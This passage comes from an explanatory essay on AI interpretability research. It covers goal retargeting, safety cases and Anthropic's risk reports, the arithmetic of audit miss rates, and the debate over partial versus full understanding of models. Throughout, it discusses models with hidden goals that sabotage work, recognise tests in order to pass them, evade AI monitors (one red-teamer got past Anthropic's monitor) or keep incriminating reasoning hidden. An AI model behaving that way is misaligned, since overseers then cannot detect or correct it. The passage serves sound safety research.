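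Wentworth answered that good shortcuts often depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a helpful guide to any destination. He also thought people were evidence for a general search process, and gave the example of someone whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The first reader objected that some other part of a person decides which of these tasks to take on. Wentworth replied that developers should change only the "outermost call", the top-level goal that all the smaller searches serve. The reader accepted that this could work in a model built that way, but still expected real systems to depend mostly on habits suited to their training.

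The maze and Craftax agents fit the reader's expectation better than Wentworth's. It is harder to tell which expectation language models fit. They take on a new task with almost every prompt, which suggests that something in them is easy to redirect, but these tasks resemble the housing and the books. Alignment researchers are more concerned with whatever makes the model follow the prompt, and no experiment has located that.

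### Choosing the wrong concept

Even a clean search could end up with the wrong goal. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) points out that developers need to know which goal they want and which encoding inside the agent corresponds to it. According to *The pointer resolution problem* (2024), a model may well have concepts for the things people care about, but those concepts could be very fuzzy.

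Two concepts can also be hard to tell apart. "What the user intends" and "what the user will approve of" match whenever the user can check the work properly, so a probe trained on such cases could pick up either concept. Rewiring the search to pursue approval would produce a model like Helper, which tells its overseer what the overseer would like to hear.

The meaning of a concept may also change as the model learns. Suppose developers aim a medical model at "a healthy patient", and it later learns that what it represented as health is several things that sometimes conflict. The edit doesn't determine which of them the model will pursue. Wentworth wanted the model to be competent enough to handle such shifts, because otherwise the target might "fall apart".

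A reader of *The Plan* thinks the difficulty is greater for human values. How people's values change as they learn and reflect depends on how human minds work, and an AI system with a different kind of mind might develop the same starting values differently. The reader argues that developers would have to aim the system at what people would want after such reflection, and doubts that a model would learn a simple concept of this by itself. A target like the user's intention may be safer, since the user can still correct the model, but only if the model has the right concept of intention.

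In December 2025, Wentworth's plan still ended with retargeting the search. He was working on the theory of natural abstraction, which he considers the main obstacle, and he said it was a wide open question how networks represent the structure of their environment.

### Which methods would it replace?

If alignment is easy, developers have little need to replace a model's goal, because training already produces acceptable ones. They can correct smaller faults in the model's character with persona vectors or by steering the model during training.

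Retargeting could replace the most other safety work in an intermediate world. If developers could overwrite Planner's goal of gaining computing power, they would no longer have to tempt it with staged opportunities or train it against a detector, and they would have less need to check its schedules for sabotage they might not understand. They would still need an audit to confirm that the edit had reached everything that drives Planner's behaviour, since the maze edits missed some of what drove behaviour there. Even *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* calls retargeting promising, because it doesn't require people to reverse engineer the whole model, but Segerie did not see how anyone could use it reliably against deception.

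In the invented example of an audit tool, the tool removed 4 percentage points of risk in the intermediate world, where 20% of the risk was left, and 0.8 points in the hard world, where 80% was left. Suppose that replacing a model's goal, when it works, removes 90% of the leftover risk. To remove as much risk as the audit tool, it would need a 22% chance of working in the intermediate world (0.22 × 20 × 0.9 ≈ 4) but only about a 1% chance in the hard world (0.011 × 80 × 0.9 ≈ 0.8). The second figure is so low because the audit tool achieves so little in the hard world.

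Even 1% may be optimistic for systems that Wentworth would not trust the method with. A failed edit could also create the same false confidence as a failed audit. If goal replacement worked reliably on very capable systems and was ready in time, alignment would by definition not be hard. But anyone who stole the model's weights could then use the same method to give it a goal of their own.

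## How reliable must interpretability be to support a safety case?

Before a company releases a powerful model, its board or a regulator may want a safety case, not just a list of tests the model passed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs have long had to write them. For an AI model, the argument has to address the possibility that the model has a hidden goal. A scan of the model's internals that finds no such goal can support the argument, but how strongly depends on how often the scan would miss one.

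### Where interpretability enters the argument

In 2024 Clymer and colleagues set out four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The system may be unable to cause one. Its developers' controls may be enough to stop it. It may be trustworthy, meaning that it behaves well even though it could cause a catastrophe. Or its developers may rely on the judgement of other AI systems they already have reason to trust. Interpretability helps mainly with trustworthiness, because that depends on what the model would do if nobody could stop it.

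Later that year Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, sketched three safety cases for models capable of sabotaging the company's research. One relied on monitoring and restricting the model, one on the incentives from its training, and one on mechanistic interpretability. In the third, researchers would study model organisms that commit sabotage, find features that are active during the sabotage, and watch for those features in the real model.

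One reader was about 80% confident that this would catch any particular attempt at sabotage, but only if the feature was necessary for the misbehaviour of every model in a diverse and realistic set, and researchers found it with very little tuning. Catching four attempts in five would cut the risk by a factor of five. Grosse wrote that none of the three sketches fully dealt with sabotage.

### What Anthropic has filed

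Anthropic has since written several complete documents of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models, committed it to writing an "affirmative case" once a model passed a certain threshold. The case would identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice version for Claude Opus 4, which had not reached the threshold. They found a very low but not negligible risk that the model's misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe. They called it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that the model met a risk level fixed in advance, and they were only estimating the risk.

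A reader who summarised the pilot noted that it used no white-box methods. Interpretability played a minor role in the reports that followed. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and its February 2026 *Risk Report* both list "exploratory interpretability" among several reasons to think the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment.

Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview cited a "limited amount" of white-box work on recent models as some reassurance. It relied more on records of real use inside the company, because those situations were not staged tests. Anthropic also steered the model to reduce its awareness of being evaluated, but acknowledged having no direct evidence that this would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real.

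Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Much of the later argument depends on this claim, because if models can't hide serious misalignment, the fact that nobody has seen any is good evidence that there isn't any. But the report lists as a limitation that models may be better at hiding than Anthropic believes. In September, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment at "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity exercises had made the company less certain.

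Outsiders have had little chance to check the evidence itself. For METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect later reviews to have different terms. A safety case that relied heavily on interpretability would need reviewers who could run the tools on the model themselves.

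### Incriminating a model and clearing it

Auditors can incriminate a model with one solid finding. To clear it, they have to show that there is nothing to find.

The blind test of Anthropic's audit by Treutlein and colleagues suggests that sabotage is easier to detect than to rule out. After two hours, the auditor was more than 97% sure that each of the three saboteurs was trying to sabotage the company, having read transcripts of their attempts. For the two harmless models, the auditor could say only that the chance of sabotage was below 50%. Those two models had also shown some worrying behaviour, which a real audit would have followed up. This audit tested behaviour, but auditors who read activations face the same difficulty. They can investigate a suspicious activation by changing the prompt, searching the training data or staging a temptation, but if they see nothing suspicious, they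 have nothing specific to test.

Evidence from a model's activations may not be enough even to incriminate it. One researcher who works on controlling misaligned models doubted that such evidence, without any bad behaviour, would convince other people that a model was deceptive.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes interpretability will eventually do both jobs. His 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* described an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably find most kinds of problem in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again to see if the treatment had worked, as doctors do with patients. Amodei expected such scans to be a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models.

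Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He feared this would be too late, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He didn't want governments to mandate the scans yet, since nobody could say what such a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose how they test their models, including how they use interpretability.

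Neel Nanda replied to this line of thinking a few weeks later. He no longer believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning ones with something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He accepted the usual argument that behaviour is easy to fake, but he thought people were holding black-box methods to a strict standard that they forgot to apply to interpretability.

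Besides the tools' errors, the lack of known answers to check them against and the chance that models learn to evade them, Nanda worried that models seem to combine some clean, readable structure with a long tail of special-case rules and half-learned habits. He guessed that deception would be in the clean part but wasn't sure, and he didn't know whether people would have to understand 99% of a model or 99.99% to rule deception out.

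When a reader mentioned a probe that had detected strategic deception with 95 to 99% accuracy, Nanda said he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations. He expected black-box methods to fall short too. His one large reservation was that AI systems might soon do thousands of years' worth of interpretability research, and he did not think he could predict what they would find.

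Nanda and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because they have different standards in mind. A tool that reliably detects most problems would meet Anthropic's goal for 2027 but could still fall far short of 99.9%.

### What a clean result is worth

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden misaligned goal. A tool flags 80% of those 100 and, by mistake, 5% of the 900 sound ones. (All these numbers are invented.) It therefore flags 80 misaligned models and 45 sound ones. Of the 875 models that get a clean result, 20 are misaligned, so a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to about 2.3%. In general,

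*chance after a clean result = p · m ÷ [p · m + (1 − p) · (1 − f)]*

where *p* is the chance beforehand, *m* is the share of misaligned models that the tool misses and *f* is the share of sound models that it flags.

An alarm also doesn't prove that a model is misaligned, since only 80 of the 125 flagged models, or 64%, are. But auditors can investigate further. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the model, the chance that it is misaligned rises to about 97%.

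Suppose a regulator will accept no more than a 0.1% chance of a hidden goal. Reducing false alarms hardly helps, because even with none, a clean result would leave a 2.2% chance. With the other numbers unchanged, the tool's miss rate, *m*, has to fall from 20% to less than about 0.9%.

The developer then has to show that the tool is this good by testing it on model organisms. A tool that misses 0.86% of misaligned models will catch all of *n* test models with a probability of (1 − 0.0086)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 350. The developer would therefore need about 350 test models without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the tool meets the standard. With one miss, it would need about 550 in total.

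The test models also have to be independent. If researchers plant the same flaw in ten models in the same way, a tool that finds it in one will probably find it in the others, so testing all ten provides little more evidence than testing one. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 hidden behaviours.

Anthropic's own trials are much smaller. Across the trials in the April report, audits missed four of 19 flawed test models. This total is rough because the trials used different methods, mostly behavioural, but the same result from a single experiment would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 40%. Anthropic says only one of the major trials involved extensive work to make the flaw hard to find.

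### When the tool is blind to the model

The arithmetic so far depends on the real model resembling the test models. A tool might find every flaw planted in the test models and still miss a goal that developed on its own in the real model.

Let *b* be the chance that the tool can't see the real model's hidden goal at all, if it has one. The overall chance of a miss is then

*b + (1 − b) · m*

Even if *m* is zero, so the tool misses nothing it is able to detect, a *b* of 10% leaves a 1.2% chance of a hidden goal after a clean result. Doing better on the test models cannot lower this figure. To reach 0.1%, the developer would have to be more than 99% sure that the tool works on the real model. Testing another hundred models of the same kind would not provide that assurance, because the real model may be of a different kind.

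A detector can do well on average and still have a blind spot like this. Anthropic uses an AI monitor to review what Claude does inside the company. By April 2026 the monitor flagged every transcript in a set of synthetic examples of dangerous or scheming behaviour. But when a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring, the monitor caught the best of the resulting strategies about 0% of the time. The monitor reads text rather than activations, but a probe could have the same weakness. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit the monitor's weaknesses unless someone described them to it. If so, the chance that the monitor misses bad behaviour depends on how capable the monitored model is.

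How reliable interpretability must be depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, the chance of a dangerous hidden goal might be 0.1% before anyone looks inside the model, so the safety case would meet the regulator's standard without interpretability. A clean result is most valuable at level 6 of Martin's ladder, before models learn to hide their thinking from the tools. Suppose that at level 7 there is a 50% chance of a hidden goal and a 70% chance that the tool can't detect it. A clean result would still leave a 42% chance of a hidden goal.

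The auditors would see the same clean result in all of these worlds. If a company thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in a world where its tools can't detect hidden goals, it has to use a *b* of at least 20%, however well the tools do in trials. *b* should be higher than that, because hidden goals are more common in such worlds. Uncertainty about how hard alignment is therefore limits how much confidence any safety case based on interpretability can justify.

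A clean result could also go out of date. Some of Nanda's readers expected future models to keep learning after release, which would change the internals that auditors had examined. He wasn't very worried. He thought the tools would break only if the later training used a sizeable fraction of the original compute, and that developers would then have the resources to redo the work.

### Checking every feature

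Another approach would avoid estimating a miss rate by examining everything in the model. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, pointed out that safety requires claims such as "a model will never lie". A claim like this is about every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the tests:

*for every input x, the model does not deliberately lie when given x*

Nobody can test a model on every input, but every input works by activating some of the model's features. If researchers had a complete list of these features, they could check each one instead, and in a sense they would have covered everything the model could do. Researchers call this hope "enumerative safety". Olah described it as vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working.

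The list would be very long. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A person checking one feature per second without a break would need about 32 years to check a billion. AI models could do most of the labelling. Olah also hoped that many features would belong to families, such as a family with one feature for each word in each language. People could then check a family at a time.

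Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that even a complete list of a model's features would not make anyone safer, because a feature is not dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that would try to shoot people or to one that can recognise a threat. He compared judging a model by its features to judging whether an object is dangerous by its atoms.

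In his view, the dangerous properties of a model are high-level abilities, such as hacking or understanding its own situation, that are made up of harmless parts. To understand its situation, for example, a model needs to know the date, where it is and what its users want, and a model without those features would be less useful. A system can also deceive people through the way its parts interact with each other and with the world, even if no single part is deceptive. Some of what drives a model's behaviour may also be outside it, as when it follows a recipe book whose instructions would not appear in any list of the model's features.

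Segerie's argument is a strong objection to using the list to clear a model, but a weaker one to using it as evidence against a model. Auditors who find something like OpenAI's toxic persona feature unusually active have a reason to investigate, even though such a feature also responds to harmless quotations. If they find nothing like it, the model may still be deceptive through a combination of features that each look innocent.

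### Several imperfect checks

Several methods together might miss fewer than 0.9% of misaligned models even if no single method does. If three tests each miss 20% of misaligned models and flag 5% of sound ones, and their errors are independent, a misaligned model passes all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). After three clean results, the chance that the model is misaligned is about 0.1%. This would meet the regulator's standard with tools no better than the one in the first example, but about 14% of sound models would set off at least one false alarm.

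Nanda recommends interpretability because, as one layer among several, it only has to detect some problems and make different mistakes from black-box methods. It doesn't have to be more accurate than they are.

The result depends heavily on how much the tests' mistakes overlap. Suppose 5% of misaligned models would pass all three tests for the same reason, perhaps because they recognise any kind of audit. Each test still misses 20% of misaligned models, but the chance that a model is misaligned after three clean results is now about 0.7%, seven times as high as before.

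One of Anthropic's trials shows how one layer of safeguards can detect what another misses. Researchers trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after people had used it several times with the same external memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit missed the sabotage because it never created those conditions, but the company's monitoring of models in use detected it. Its monitoring of training data also flagged the examples that had taught the model this behavior.

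Other layers share weaknesses. Claude models grade, monitor and audit other Claude models, so they might all miss the same fault or even cover for one another. To check for this, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves, some chosen at random. They found few important misses and no sign of collusion. Olah warned in 2023 that handing interpretability over to AI would tend to make its failures more like those of other safety methods. Natural language autoencoders are an example, because they use a copy of the suspect model to describe that model's internal states.

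A single training mistake can also weaken several layers at once. Because of a technical error, the reward signal for Mythos Preview took the model's private reasoning into account in 8% of training episodes. This could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which would make every monitor and auditor that reads it less effective.

Anthropic found it difficult to build a safety case out of separate arguments. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says the pilot report took six months and required information from hundreds of people. The traditional plan rested on three claims: that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, that it is aligned and that its developers can control it. This plan was inadequate for current models, which could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring.

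The April report instead relies on both evidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt sabotage and evidence that monitoring and security would stop it. But both kinds of evidence depend partly on the model being bad at acting covertly. A model that could reliably keep secrets might pass the alignment assessment and also get past the monitors, so both could fail together. Interpretability could make them more independent, but only as long as models can't control their activations as well as they control what they write.

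## Is partial or full understanding the better bet?

A tool that reads only part of a model can miss what happens in the rest. Researchers who understood a whole model could find any goal it had, even a hidden one. They might also learn how training shapes models in general, and so predict what later models will do. This is the hope behind the route that Nanda's longlist calls scientific understanding. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer networks. A few days later Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of the attempt.

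### Why Google DeepMind changed course

*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* lists obstacles to full understanding. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which hides what the first part did. Models also now reason at length and use tools, so explaining one action means explaining a long series of steps. Meanwhile, models have begun to cheat, deceive people and recognise tests, so researchers can study these problems directly.

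The team now ties each project to a "proxy task", an objective test that should track progress on a real safety problem. One example is extracting the hidden goal of a model organism. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team advises them to stop after about two weeks and look for such a test. If they can't find one, they should usually move on.

Much of this advice came from the team's experience trying to improve SAEs, which took up a large part of 2024. The team measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations from a given number of active features. The error went down, but nobody could say what a smaller error would let them do.

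Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues learned more from a practical test. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying), then tested them on different requests and jailbreaks. They expected a probe built from a few SAE features to generalize better because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. The SAEs also failed to capture some of the relevant information. An ordinary probe trained on activations rebuilt by an SAE scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar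 prompts than one trained on the original activations, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. A feature for question marks separated the harmless examples from the others well, because only the harmless ones contained questions. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such accidental patterns about as well.

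A later experiment gives another reason to distrust reconstruction error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an SAE found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation. But three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all common. Missing rare features is a serious weakness in an audit, because a feature connected with a hidden goal might rarely be active.

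Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while keeping some of the SAEs' components random. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard test of how interpretable the features are, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of precise edits, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. So a good score on these tests doesn't show that an SAE has found the features a model uses. But this is evidence only against SAEs and the way people measured them, and Gao's case doesn't depend on SAEs.

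### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao first argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that behaviour often can't show which explanation of a model is right, for example whether it is scheming. He compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by making it print messages, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. He likens understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Google DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance is a counterexample, because the team explained Gemini's behaviour by editing its instructions. But Gemini had written down its reasons, which a scheming model might not do.

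His second argument is that the most important future systems will probably be very different from today's. If researchers know why an alignment method works, it is more likely to keep working, or they may at least see in advance that it will fail. A method that works for unknown reasons could stop working at any time.

His main evidence comes from small models that he and his colleagues trained on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They forced most of each model's weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally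 well.

One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and a second neuron's value is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information between words, then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Understanding one model therefore helped to predict a failure in others, which is a small example of what Gao hopes for.

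Gao contrasts these circuits with a well-known 2022 result on indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit that researchers found for this task in a language model contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao's circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

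Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained its models to be simple while the 2022 researchers had to explain an existing one. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. To study an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They could then change a concept in a sparse model and transfer the change to the ordinary one. This worked in two simple cases, though less strongly in one.

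*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain many individual weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. This also suggests that the simplicity comes partly from the training.

### How to check a circuit

A circuit can look convincing and still be wrong or incomplete. The usual check is to replace everything outside the circuit with its average activation and measure how well the model still does the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the score

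*faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(whole model) − m(nothing))*

where *m* measures performance and "nothing" means that averages replace the entire network. If the whole model scores 5, the circuit alone 4.6 and nothing 1, faithfulness is 3.6 ÷ 4, or 0.9. Researchers also do the reverse and replace only the circuit with averages. If the rest of the model still does the task well, the circuit is incomplete.

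The result depends on details of the test. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components, including those the explanation doesn't mention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that this can make a circuit look better than it is. It also reports that no single combination of method and measure recovers the whole indirect-object circuit. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), changing how researchers remove the other components can reverse the ranking of two methods.

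Causal scrubbing is stricter because it tests the explanation as well as the choice of components. Suppose researchers think a neuron represents only the type of quotation mark. They replace its activation with one from an unrelated text with the same type of mark. If they are right, the model should behave as before.

Gao's team used averages over all of the model's training text, which is a harder test than averaging over the examples of one task, but easier than full causal scrubbing. He admits that the strictest measures researchers can think of give every existing method "a score of precisely zero". This shows how far away full understanding is, but Gao takes it as a sign that the field has a clear way to measure progress, by whether its methods pass stricter and stricter tests.

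### Can anyone understand a whole model?

One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that its goal was possible, because a capable model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Gao might reply that a person only has to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model could overturn it. If Gao would settle for answers that are more reliable than today's but not certain, the reader saw no reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic.

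*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed them and they are closed, deterministic systems. It adds that since biologists aren't discouraged, AI researchers shouldn't be either. This is a good reason to expect progress, but biology has been useful without anyone fully understanding an organism, so the comparison supports aiming for partial understanding at least as well as it supports aiming for full understanding.

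In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, responded to the dispute with *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks for people to try to explain. Some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC more or less understood one of these with 32 parameters, but not one with 432.

To meet ARC's demanding standard, researchers have to work out a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples, and count every fact they check. Each yes-or-no fact, such as whether a weight is positive, counts as one bit. For a network with ten parameters, they checked 18 such facts and two near-equalities that count as 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. Training probably had to select the weights about that precisely, so ARC considers the explanation complete. The researchers used it to predict an error rate of one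 in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of test examples to measure.

The researchers found that some neurons in the 432-parameter network keep track of the largest number so far. Using this idea, they built a network by hand that was 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the original. But they couldn't match most of the original's neurons to their design or efficiently calculate the original's accuracy, so they still didn't fully understand how it does the task.

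Two results from later in 2026 are more encouraging. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculated the average output of a simple kind of network from its weights, more efficiently than by testing it on random inputs. Such calculations could eventually estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in tests. But these networks had random weights and had not been trained.

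In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into many simple pieces, only a few of which should matter for any one input. To check this, they searched for the combination of supposedly irrelevant pieces whose removal would do the most damage, and trained the pieces to withstand it. This test is harder to pass than one that uses averages or random removals. They then rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotion words, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected. This answers part of the objection to Gao's evidence, because the method takes apart a model that already exists. But a predictable edit to one behaviour is a much lower standard than ARC's.

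### Do partial tools have a ceiling?

Another of Gao's readers argued that even useful partial tools help only up to a point, because developers who act on a tool's warnings will tend to favour models that the tool can't read. Full understanding might raise that limit, because developers could trace a fault to its cause and correct it there. It might also be harder for a model to evade. Another reader thought the problem was worse, because a capable model might encrypt its thoughts.

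The evidence for such a ceiling is mixed. The small models that researchers trained against regularly updated probes stayed readable, but they had no hidden aims to protect. Training could also push deceptive processing into whatever part of a model a method leaves unexplained, so a method that explains 90% of a model does not provide 90% of the protection. Ambitious methods therefore have the same ceiling until they are nearly complete.

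Partial methods may also get in the way of better ones. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging interpretability tools by whether they beat black-box methods rewards good scores instead of understanding. Its example is the NLA, whose descriptions can be false and don't show which part of an activation they came from. Both complaints are fair, but the NLA helped an auditor find a hidden motive more often, and no method that aims at full understanding has yet done anything similar on a model of that size.

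### What each bet assumes

The comments on Google DeepMind's post turned into an argument about how hard alignment is. One critic said important scientific discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their impact, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only ideas that would be useful within ten years. He wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeded, let people know in advance that a system was safe. He described relying on anything less as "getting lucky".

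Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world comes from small steps. He thought methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of this beforehand. He expected most people to agree unless they believed alignment was very hard. The critic put the chance of catastrophe below 50% but still didn't trust small steps. Shah found this strange, because many modest improvements should be able to change an uncertain outcome.

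The time available matters as much as the difficulty of alignment. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives in two to five. Going from ARC's 32-parameter network to a model with 100 billion parameters would take almost 32 doublings. Researchers would have to double the size of the largest network they fully understand about every four months to get there in ten years, or about every two months to get there in five. A general method could let them skip many of these steps, and AI systems could do much of the work, which is partly why one of Gao's readers thought full understanding might still arrive in time.

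*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) gives a reason for pursuing full understanding that doesn't depend on any deadline, which is that curiosity can lead to discoveries nobody could have predicted. Bau's example is Galileo, who pointed a telescope at the sky when Venetian craftsmen were already making useful spectacles from the same glass. After a reader pointed out that Galileo already had deep questions about the heavens, Bau revised the essay to say so. Google DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should let curiosity guide their work, but thinks too many already do.

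If alignment is easy, partial tools are enough for ordinary faults. They are also the better bet at levels 4 to 6 of Martin's ladder, especially if time is short, because they already produce some evidence and models at those levels don't yet evade them. Partial tools stop being reliable at level 7, and level 8 requires a theory of how models generalise, which only the ambitious programme aims to provide. So the case for full understanding is strongest if alignment is hard and there is plenty of time. Someone who expects alignment to be hard and powerful AI to arrive within five years has little reason to be confident in either bet.

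Gao and colleagues suggest a compromise that would take less time. Researchers could train a sparse model to imitate a leading model only on one important subject, such as deception, and use what they learn in a safety case. They would have much less to understand, but they would also have to show that nothing outside the part they studied affects how the leading model deceives people.

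## What is left for interpretability if alignment is very hard?

If no technique will align very capable AI in time, understanding a model cannot make it safe. It could still help people discover this and persuade others to stop building such systems. Anthropic planned for both in *Core views on AI safety*, and its case for interpretability depends partly on what interpretability could reveal about a model that passes every test.

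### Two explanations for a perfect score

Suppose Anthropic's training methods produce a model that behaves properly even on very hard tests, including "honeypots", which are staged situations that tempt the model to misbehave. The company might then be in a very optimistic scenario, where the model is aligned, or in one of the most pessimistic, where the model recognises the tests and behaves well to pass them. Anthropic wrote that telling the two apart "seems nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability".

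The score itself doesn't help, as Bayes' rule shows:

*odds of the worst scenario after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass in the worst ÷ chance of a pass in the best)*

If the model would pass 99% of the time in either scenario, the ratio is 1, so the test does not change the odds, and neither would a thousand more tests of the same kind.

### Is it nearly impossible without interpretability?

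*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a question of statistical identifiability, meaning whether the available evidence could ever single out one explanation. The paper considers models that can adjust their behaviour to any signal that tends to accompany testing. If every test contains such a signal, a model that is always honest and one that is honest only when it detects the signal will produce identical results, however many tests researchers run.

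This holds only if the second model recognizes every test, because a single one that it mistakes for real life could expose it. Current models still make that mistake occasionally, according to *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think this period is already ending. Good scores are also hard to interpret. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate doesn't show how often the model would fail under slightly different conditions, or how small a misalignment the test could detect.

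Besides tests, knowledge of how training affects models is another alternative to interpretability. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. Its alignment assessment was one of four reasons. The others were its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes deliberately designed to cause problems, and the particular training that the current models had received. Someone who knows what usually makes models misaligned can check whether a new model's training included it.

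So "nearly impossible" seems too strong for models that closely resemble their predecessors. But the same report lists as a limitation that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. In the most pessimistic scenarios they do, and experience with earlier models is then weak evidence about the next one.

### Is it merely very difficult with interpretability?

A weak tool for detecting deception can provide good evidence for the worst scenario but hardly any for the best. As an invented example, suppose the two scenarios are equally likely, and the tool detects deception in 10% of deceptive models and wrongly reports it in 1% of honest ones. If the tool reports deception, the chance of the worst scenario rises from 50% to 91%. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 48%.

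Some evidence suggests that current tools can detect concealment in a leading model. According to Failure-First's *Mythos system card analysis*, Anthropic's tools regularly revealed representations of rule-breaking, concealment and strategic manipulation while Claude Mythos Preview was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. But researchers could see the bad actions and knew where to look. They would have no such starting point with a model that passed every test.

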